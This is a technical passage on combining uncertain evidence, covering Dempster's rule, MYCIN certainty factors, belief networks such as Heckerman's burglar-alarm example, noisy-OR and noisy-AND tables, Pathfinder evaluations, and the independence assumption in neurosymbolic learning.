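| Uncommitted (0.2) | B: 0.14 | Uncommitted: 0.06 |

The belief in "A and B" is 0.56, and the belief in "A or B" is 0.56 + 0.24 + 0.14 = 0.94, since each of those three statements implies it. These match the product and the probabilistic sum, but the plausibility of "A and B" is 1, because neither report contains evidence against it. If the leftover 0.2 and 0.3 had gone to "not A" and "not B", the belief in "A and B" and its plausibility would both be 0.56, and the result would be ordinary probability.

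The beliefs in A and B do not determine the belief in "A and B". Suppose a single report covers both conditions and puts 0.7 on "A and B" and 0.1 on A alone, leaving 0.2 uncommitted. The beliefs in A and B are again 0.8 and 0.7, but the belief in "A and B" is now 0.7. With other masses, the same beliefs in A and B can give any value from 0.5 to 0.7. These are the Fréchet bounds again, and the minimum is right when the statements that carry mass are nested one inside the other, as in possibility theory.

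Dempster's rule gave 0.56 because it multiplies, which is justified only if errors in the two reports are independent. They are not independent if both reports depend on one sample that someone may have swapped. The rule also counts a repeated report twice, so two copies of a report that supports A to degree 0.8 combine to 0.96. Quinlan pointed out that the independence assumption is as doubtful in a network with shared evidence as the one MYCIN relied on. He described one system, by Garvey, Lowrance and Fischler, that used Dempster's rule only for reports that came directly from sensors. For later conclusions, it used only the strongest piece of evidence.

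If one rule supports *Pseudomonas* to degree 0.4 and another opposes it to degree 0.8, the product, 0.32, is assigned to a contradiction. Dempster's rule discards that mass and divides the rest by 0.68, which gives a belief of 0.12 for *Pseudomonas* and 0.71 against it. MYCIN's revised function would give a single CF of −0.67. With equal evidence for and against, MYCIN's CF is 0, as if there were no evidence, whereas the belief function retains support on both sides, which Gordon and Shortliffe thought more realistic. When two sources contradict each other with certainty, however, no mass remains and Dempster's rule is undefined.

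When two rules support the same hypothesis, Dempster's rule gives the same result as MYCIN's parallel function, so 0.4 and 0.7 combine to 0.82 under both. Gordon and Shortliffe therefore proposed keeping the certainty factors on the rules and replacing only the step that merges conclusions, but they had not implemented the change. It would not have affected how premises are scored, because their calculation starts from the degree to which an already scored premise supports its conclusion.

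Lucas and van der Gaag (1991), in *Principles of Expert Systems*, point out that the theory of belief functions provides a function for merging rules but none for scoring an "and" or an "or", or for passing an uncertain premise to a conclusion. In the expert system SPERIL, which used belief functions, Mitsuru Ishizuka took the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", and used multiplication to pass uncertainty from premise to conclusion. Lucas and van der Gaag call the result "simple, but hardly satisfying". A builder could instead put masses on combinations of conditions, as in the tables above, but the number of possible statements grows so fast that this quickly becomes impractical. Gordon and Shortliffe note that even with MYCIN's conclusions, a hierarchy of organism families would make the computation grow exponentially.

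### The same operators in machine learning

The choice of operator now also matters in training neural networks. Some researchers train a network to follow logical rules by scoring how fully its outputs satisfy each rule and adjusting the network to raise that score. The adjustment is computed from the slope of the score, so the slope of the "and" operator matters as much as its value.

Suppose a rule requires both A and B, and the network assigns them 0.8 and 0.7. Under the minimum, only B affects the score, so A gets no correction. Under the product, both get corrections, because a small increase in A raises the score by 0.7 times that amount, and a small increase in B raises it by 0.8 times that amount. The Łukasiewicz operator corrects both equally, but its slope is zero wherever its output is 0. A rule with ten conditions scores 0 if each is at 0.9 or less, so the network would learn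 nothing from a long rule unless the rule was already nearly satisfied.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2022), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, studied a large collection of operators in this setting and found many, including some of the best known, highly unsuitable. The combinations that improved learning most did not obey the usual laws of logic. MYCIN's critics did not judge operators by how much they improve learning, and an operator can improve learning without giving correct probabilities.

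*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) proves that training under the independence assumption pushes neural networks towards overconfidence. For example, suppose the rule is that a traffic light is not both red and green, and the network has no evidence about which colour is lit. It should give each colour a probability of 0.5, but multiplying these gives "red and green" a probability of 0.25, so the network scores only 0.75 on a rule that is always true. It can reach a score of 1 only by giving one colour a probability of 0.

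Almost the same question arises in programs that check the reasoning of language models. A verifier gives each step of a solution a probability of being correct, and the solution is right only if every step is. A solution with twelve steps at 0.95 scores higher than one with five steps at 0.9 under the minimum (0.95 to 0.9) but lower under the product (0.54 to 0.59). Neither operator is exact, because a mistake in one step also makes the steps that build on it doubtful.

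The choice may matter little in practice. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) used a verifier to pick the best of many sampled answers to competition mathematics problems. Multiplying the verifier's step scores got 78.2% of the problems right, and taking the minimum did about as well. Picking the best answer depends only on the order of the scores, so this result is weak evidence about whether either operator gives a trustworthy probability.

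The Fréchet bounds can be used to check a language model's forecasts without choosing an operator. If a model forecasts A at 0.8 and B at 0.7, its forecast for "A and B" should lie between 0.5 and 0.7. If its forecast is 0.75, a trader could sell it a bet on "A and B" at that price, buy a bet on B from it at 0.70, and make at least 0.05 whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built an automatic test from such violations and measured each by the profit a trader could make. Models that were more consistent also tended to have better Brier scores, which measure the squared error of probability forecasts, so the test gives some indication of accuracy before the events have happened. The test can catch a forecast of 0.75 for "A and B", but it accepts both 0.56, the product of the two forecasts, and 0.7, their minimum.

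## Belief networks and exact probabilistic inference

The consistency check accepts both 0.56 and 0.7 because the probabilities of A and B do not determine how often they occur together. A belief network records that missing information. It has a node for each uncertain variable and an arrow from one node to another wherever the first directly affects the probability of the second. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes whose arrows point to it. The arrows must not form a loop.

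Several people invented such graphs independently, including the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921 and the statistician I. J. Good in 1961. Expert-system builders began using them in the 1980s, after Judea Pearl and others found efficient ways to compute with them.

### The burglar alarm

Heckerman illustrates the idea with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr Watson telephones to say that he can hear Holmes's burglar alarm. Watson is a practical joker, but Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the alarm too. Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set the alarm off, and that the radio would report an earthquake. These are the network's tables:

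| Node | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | None | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | None | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | Burglary, earthquake | 0.01 with neither, 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.96 with both |
| Newscast | Earthquake | 0.9 after an earthquake, 0.0002 otherwise |
| Watson's call | Alarm | 0.8 if the alarm sounded, 0.4 otherwise |
| Gibbons's call | Alarm | 0.4 if the alarm sounded, 0.04 otherwise |

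To get the probability of any complete story, we multiply one entry from each table. Using initials for the six nodes:

p(E, B, A, N, W, G) = p(E) × p(B) × p(A|E,B) × p(N|E) × p(W|A) × p(G|A)

For example, the probability of a burglary, no earthquake, an alarm, no newscast and two calls is 0.9997 × 0.0001 × 0.95 × 0.9998 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 0.00003. The tables contain twelve numbers, whereas a full list of probabilities for six yes-or-no variables needs 63.

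Missing arrows reduce the number of probabilities the network needs, and each one is an assumption. No arrow runs from the burglary to Watson's call, so once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, learning of a burglary would not change his estimate of whether Watson would ring. If Watson could see the burglar from his window, the builder would add that arrow, and Watson's table would grow from two entries to four. MYCIN's formulas made such assumptions for every rule at once, whereas a network's builder makes each one separately and can withdraw it.

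A belief network can represent an unreliable observation as a separate node. *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems* (Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues, 1993) describes CHILD, a network for diagnosing "blue" babies, who are born with heart defects. One node represents whether the baby's left ventricle is enlarged, and another represents what the referring hospital reports about it. The conditional probability table linking them allows for 5% false positives and 10% false negatives. A positive report raises the probability of one defect from 22% to 64%. MYCIN would have attached a certainty factor (CF) to the finding and taken the minimum CF when combining it with other findings in a rule's premise.

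### Why the rule from alarm to burglary fails

Heckerman also writes the Holmes story as rules. Watson's call supports the alarm with a CF of 0.5, Gibbons's call supports it with 0.9, and the alarm supports a burglary with 0.99. Parallel combination gives the alarm 0.95, and multiplying by 0.99 gives the burglary 0.94.

These strengths agree with the network if we define the CF by the likelihood ratio, as Heckerman did in 1986. For instance, Gibbons's call is ten times as probable if the alarm sounded as if it did not, which corresponds to a CF of 0.9. In the network, the two calls together multiply the odds of a burglary by 16, a CF of 0.94, so the rules are correct up to this point.

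Now the radio reports an earthquake. Two more rules lead from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). The alarm's CF rises to 0.997, which raises the burglary's to 0.99. But an earthquake would account for the alarm, so Holmes should now think a burglary less likely.

The network gets this right. The table below starts from a million evenings, of which about 100 have a burglary but no earthquake. On those evenings, both neighbours call with probability 0.32 if the alarm sounds and 0.016 if it doesn't, so the expected number of evenings with both calls is 30.5.

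| What happened | Evenings with both calls | Evenings with both calls and a newscast |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19,032 | 3.8 |
| Burglary only | 30.5 | 0.006 |
| Earthquake only | 23.0 | 20.7 |
| Both | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| **Probability of a burglary** | 0.16% | 0.06% |
| **Probability that the alarm sounded** | 17% | 73% |

The newscast makes the alarm more probable and the burglary less probable. On the CF scale, support for a burglary falls from 0.94 to 0.83, while the rules raise it to 0.99. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" cannot produce this drop because it passes on any increase in belief in the alarm, whatever caused the increase. Pearl's 1988 book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* explains that evidence from an effect of the alarm, such as a telephone call, should raise belief in the alarm's causes, but evidence from one cause should not raise belief in the others.

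An extra rule, "if earthquake, then burglary" with a CF of −0.7, would not fix the system. If nobody had telephoned, the newscast should not change Holmes's belief in a burglary. But the rules would give a burglary a CF of 0.94 through the alarm and −0.7 through the new rule, which combine to about 0.8. Heckerman concludes that an accurate rule base would need a rule for every combination of the three observations. That makes eight rules here, and 1,024 for ten observations.

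A CF can also be misleading on its own. Even before the newscast, Holmes has a CF of 0.94 for a burglary, but its probability is 0.16% because burglaries are rare and Watson often rings for no reason.

### "And" and "or" as tables

In a belief network, "A and B" can be a node with A and B as its parents. Its table contains only ones and zeros, as does the table for "A or B":

| A | B | Probability of "A and B" | Probability of "A or B" |
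|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 1 | 1 |
| True | False | 0 | 1 |
| False | True | 0 | 1 |
| False | False | 0 | 0 |

The rest of the network, not these tables, specifies how A and B are related. If A and B are unconnected and have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, "A and B" has a probability of 0.56, their product. If both are findings from one sample that someone may have swapped, the builder adds a node for the swap with arrows to both findings, and the network gives the earlier example its true value of 0.86. If A is "the organism is *E. coli*" and B is "the organism is *Klebsiella*", both are values of a single node, so "A and B" has a probability of 0 and "A or B" has the sum of their probabilities, 0.9 in Adams's example.

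The calculation also works when the evidence is incomplete. In the example of two laboratory reports, one positive report raised the probability of "A and B" from 0.25 to 0.45, but MYCIN's minimum left the premise at 0. A network with a node for each report also gives 0.45. The network can also reason backwards. If the program learns that "A and B" is false and A is true, B's probability falls to 0.

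A builder can also leave out the "and" node and make A and B direct parents of the conclusion. The conclusion's table then gives an answer for each combination of conditions, like the table that Cohen and colleagues proposed for angina. But here the network calculates the probability of each combination, so the builder need not assume that the conditions are independent.

### Noisy-OR and noisy-AND

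A strict "or" is too rigid for most causes. Burglars sometimes avoid setting off the alarm, and alarms sometimes sound for no reason. The noisy-OR table allows for both. If cause i would produce the effect on its own with probability p_i, and p_0 is the probability that the effect occurs when none of the listed causes is present, then

p(effect) = 1 − (1 − p_0) × (the product of 1 − p_i over the causes that are present)

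The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails to produce it. Max Henrion added p_0, called the leak. The basic idea is older, and *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013), a reissue of Heckerman's 1993 paper, traces it to Good's 1961 work.

Holmes's alarm fits this formula. The leak is 0.01. A burglary alone gives an alarm probability of 0.95, so the burglary's strength must be 0.949, because 1 − 0.99 × 0.051 is 0.95. An earthquake alone gives 0.2, so its strength is 0.192. For both together, the formula gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.051 × 0.808 = 0.96, the fourth entry in the alarm's table. The leak and the two strengths are therefore enough to fill in all four entries.

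Without the leak, the noisy-OR formula for two causes is X + Y × (1 − X), the same as MYCIN's parallel combination. MYCIN used the formula to merge evidence for a hypothesis, whereas noisy-OR uses it to predict an effect from its causes.

Heckerman and Breese (1994), in *Causal Independence for Probability Assessment and Inference Using Bayesian Networks*, build a noisy-OR from strict AND and OR tables. Each cause has a hidden mechanism that may block it, and the effect occurs if at least one cause is present and not blocked. The formula assumes that the hidden mechanisms are independent of one another, but the causes themselves can be dependent. For example, if looters follow earthquakes, the network's builder can draw an arrow from earthquake to burglary without changing the alarm's table.

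Their own example suggests how the independence assumption could fail. In a network that diagnoses printing problems in Windows, a programming bug spoils the print data if the document uses a certain font. Too little disk space also spoils the data, unless the document is small. If documents in that font tend to be large, the two mechanisms are not independent.

Some causes do not fit the noisy-OR. Two drugs that are harmless separately but dangerous together each have a strength of 0, so the formula predicts no danger from the combination. The formula also cannot represent a power cut that stops the alarm, because adding a cause in a noisy-OR can never lower the probability of the effect.

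*A New Look at Causal Independence* (Heckerman and Breese, 2013), a reissue of a 1994 paper, describes the general assumption that the order in which the causes appear makes no difference and that the impact of one cause does not depend on which others have already acted. The assumption resembles MYCIN's modularity, but it applies to a single table and runs from causes to an effect.

Replacing the final "or" with an "and" gives a noisy-AND, which *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* lists as another case of causal independence. Let p_i be the probability that condition i does its part when it holds, and q_i the probability that something else does that part when it doesn't. Then

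p(effect) = (the product of p_i over the conditions that hold) × (the product of q_i over those that do not)

Suppose a page prints only if the job reaches the printer and the printer finds paper. The job arrives with probability 0.95 if the printer is online and never arrives if it is offline. The printer finds paper with probability 0.9 if the tray has paper, and with probability 0.1 if the tray is empty, since there may be paper in a second tray. If the printer is online and the tray has paper, the page prints with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. If the printer is online but the tray is empty, the probability is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, and if the printer is offline, it is 0. This is a noisy-AND, where p_i is the probability that step i succeeds when its condition holds, and q_i is the probability that it succeeds when the condition doesn't hold. If every p_i is 1 and every q_i is 0, the noisy-AND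 becomes a strict AND.

### Comparing networks with certainty factors

In their 1992 paper, Heckerman and Shortliffe concluded that the belief network overcomes many of the certainty-factor model's limitations and is a promising way to build practical expert systems. They based this conclusion on theory, not on a test of diagnostic accuracy.

*An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* tests the methods in Pathfinder, the program for lymph node diseases. Pathfinder's expert pathologist rated the output on 24 cases from 0 to 10, without knowing which method had produced it. Simple Bayes averaged 8.52, and updating by odds averaged 7.33. But the two methods scored identically when Heckerman weighed each wrong diagnosis by its harm to the patient, so the expert's lower rating of odds updating did not correspond to worse treatment.

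*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared simple Bayes with a belief network on 53 cases. It measured harm in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death.

| | Simple Bayes | Belief network |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's average rating | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses that agreed with the expert's standard | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Average loss to the patient, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |
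| Approximate hours to build | 48 | 85 |

The loss figures depend on the few cases in which the diagnoses differed from the standard, and a difference that large would have arisen by chance about 8% of the time. Nathwani supplied both the network's probabilities and the standard, which may have favoured the newer version. The design could not show either program outperforming him.

The researchers also looked at the 12 cases in which the network's rating was higher by more than 1.5 points. Representing the dependencies had helped in eight, but the pathologist had entered findings that depended on one another in only three of those. In the other five, the benefit was indirect, because Nathwani gave better probabilities for a feature when he could consider each value of a related feature separately instead of averaging over them in his head.

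A broad disease category can make findings dependent on each other, as with necrotizing lymphadenitis, which has two subtypes. One always shows dead tissue and sometimes many plasma cells (a type of immune cell), while the other may lack dead tissue but never has many plasma cells. A patient with many plasma cells and no dead tissue can have neither subtype. Simple Bayes did not rule out the disease in this case because it treated both subtypes as one category with independent findings. Giving each subtype its own entry in the network removed the error.

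### What networks cost

The experts had to supply 230 numbers for CHILD's 20 variables. A full table for 20 variables with three values each would need about 3.5 billion. Pathfinder's network required 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani supplied 13,736 of them, and a technique called partitions derived the rest. The simple Bayes version was less accurate and had needed 16,620 numbers from him, but working out the network's structure took another 35 hours.

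Noisy-OR reduces the number of probabilities needed when an effect has many causes. For ten yes-or-no causes, it needs ten probabilities plus a leak probability instead of 1,024. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) gives an example where each variable has several levels and the count falls from 54 to 10. *Knowledge Engineering for Large Belief Networks* (2013) also extends the method to variables with several levels, for a large medical network called CPCS. According to lecture slides by Koller, the number of parameters in CPCS fell from 133,931,430 to 8,254.

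Exact inference can also be slow. Suppose n independent nodes are each true with probability 0.5, and strict "and", "or" and "not" tables connect them to represent a logical formula. The probability that the formula is true is then the number of ways to satisfy it, divided by 2^n. A program that computes exact probabilities in any network can therefore count the solutions of any formula. This makes exact inference #P-hard, so computer scientists expect it to take exponential time in the worst case.

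Exact inference in many real networks takes much less computation than in the worst case. It is fast in tree-shaped networks, and in others the amount of computation depends mainly on how many variables the algorithm has to handle together. Heckerman and Breese describe a medical network of 32 nodes, one of which has 11 parents, where the largest working table had 8,192 entries. Breaking the 11-way interaction into a chain of smaller steps reduced the largest table to 1,536 entries and the total size of the tables to about a third.

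One of Heckerman and Shwe's models is a noisy-OR network in which diseases are competing explanations for the same findings. They knew of no practical algorithm that could solve it exactly for cases with as many findings as theirs, so they used random sampling, which took up to three hours per case on a computer of the time. The model equivalent to MYCIN's parallel combination took less than a second.

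Finally, a builder can no longer write the knowledge one rule at a time. Adding thunderstorms as a cause of Holmes's alarm would double the alarm's table from four entries to eight, although noisy-OR would require only one new number. Changing one probability can also require changes elsewhere in the network. In Pathfinder, if a feature could not occur in some disease, Nathwani had no reason to give probabilities for other features in that situation. If he later decided that it could occur, he had to remember to fill in the missing entries. Such an omission caused one of the three cases in which simple Bayes clearly outperformed the network.

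However, a network lets the expert give probabilities in either direction between evidence and hypothesis, and computes the reverse by Bayes' theorem. MYCIN's rules had to run from evidence to hypothesis, but Heckerman reports that physicians prefer to judge how often a disease causes a symptom. That figure also does not change when the disease becomes more common.

### Logical rules and neural networks

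Some current systems, such as DeepProbLog and Scallop, take their probabilities from a neural network instead of an expert, an approach called neurosymbolic learning. Suppose the training data consists of pairs of handwritten digits, labelled only with their sum. The neural network assigns a probability to each possible reading of each digit. The logical part of the system finds every pair of readings with the right sum, multiplies the two probabilities in each pair and adds up the products. Training then adjusts the neural network to raise this total.

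If the neural network reads the first digit as 1 with probability 0.7 and 7 with probability 0.3, and the second as 2 with probability 0.9 and 3 with probability 0.1, the probability that they add up to 3 is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Unlike scoring rules with fuzzy operators, this method adds up the probabilities of complete cases, as a belief network does. But the multiplication assumes that the readings are independent given the image. A belief network represents this assumption with an arrow from the image to every symbol and no arrows between symbols. The neural network then needs only n outputs for n yes-or-no symbols, instead of a probability for each of 2^n combinations.

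Van Krieken and colleagues object that such a system cannot remain undecided between valid answers. Their traffic-light rule allows only red, only green, or neither. With no further evidence, a sensible system would give each of these three possibilities a probability of 1/3. But independent outputs can satisfy the rule completely only if at least one light is certainly off.

They prove that the same thing happens with other rules. Independent outputs satisfy a rule with certainty only if the network assigns probability 0 or 1 to enough symbols to guarantee the rule, whatever the other symbols are. When they trained independent outputs on the traffic-light rule alone, every run ended with one light certain to be off, as the theorem predicts.

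The system could remove the forbidden combination afterwards. If red and green each have probability 0.5, deleting "both" and rescaling leaves 1/3 for each of the three remaining combinations. But Van Krieken and colleagues argue that training never settles at these probabilities, because it scores the outputs before the deletion and keeps pushing them towards certainty.

Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, attribute the bias towards arbitrary certainty to the training method instead. The usual loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, also covers examples that break the rule, and they argue that van Krieken and colleagues left this part out. In their test, a handwritten one represented a light that was on and a zero represented a light that was off. Two neural networks, one per light, learned from 3,200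 pairs of images labelled only as keeping or breaking the rule, and did not develop the bias.

They also trained a single network that gave a separate probability to each of the four combinations, and so did not assume independence. Over twenty runs, the network tended to give most of the probability to one permitted combination, whichever permitted pair it was given. Which combination it favored depended on the random starting point. This is their strongest evidence that dropping independence does not solve the problem by itself. Van Krieken and colleagues found similar results in their experiments, where unrestricted outputs covered more of the valid answers but still gathered near the extremes.

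However, the test with two networks does not cover the case that worried van Krieken and colleagues, in which an image leaves open which light is on. The labels in the test determine what every image means. A pair of ones breaks the rule, so both networks must learn to read a one as "on". A one beside a zero keeps the rule, so the zero must mean "off". Independent outputs can express these readings perfectly because they are certain. When an image is ambiguous, the label "keeps the rule" still pushes one of the outputs to zero, whatever the network has learned from other images. Real traffic lights would also supply few examples of a broken rule.

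A follow-up paper, *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025), reaches much the same conclusion about when independence is adequate. It can be adequate when the input determines the value of every symbol, but it fails when part of the scene is hidden, as when something blocks a self-driving car's view, or when a planner has incomplete information. Even when independent outputs could represent the correct answer, training may not find it. For example, if the only rule is that two lights must differ, a network that reads every "on" as "off" and vice versa still satisfies it.

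Several newer methods relax the independence assumption, and van Krieken and colleagues report that these improve accuracy significantly. One method averages several sets of independent outputs. If one set gives "red only" a probability of 1 and another gives "green only" a probability of 1, their average can give each answer a probability of 0.5 and red and green together a probability of 0. But the number of sets needed to cover every valid answer can grow exponentially with the number of symbols.
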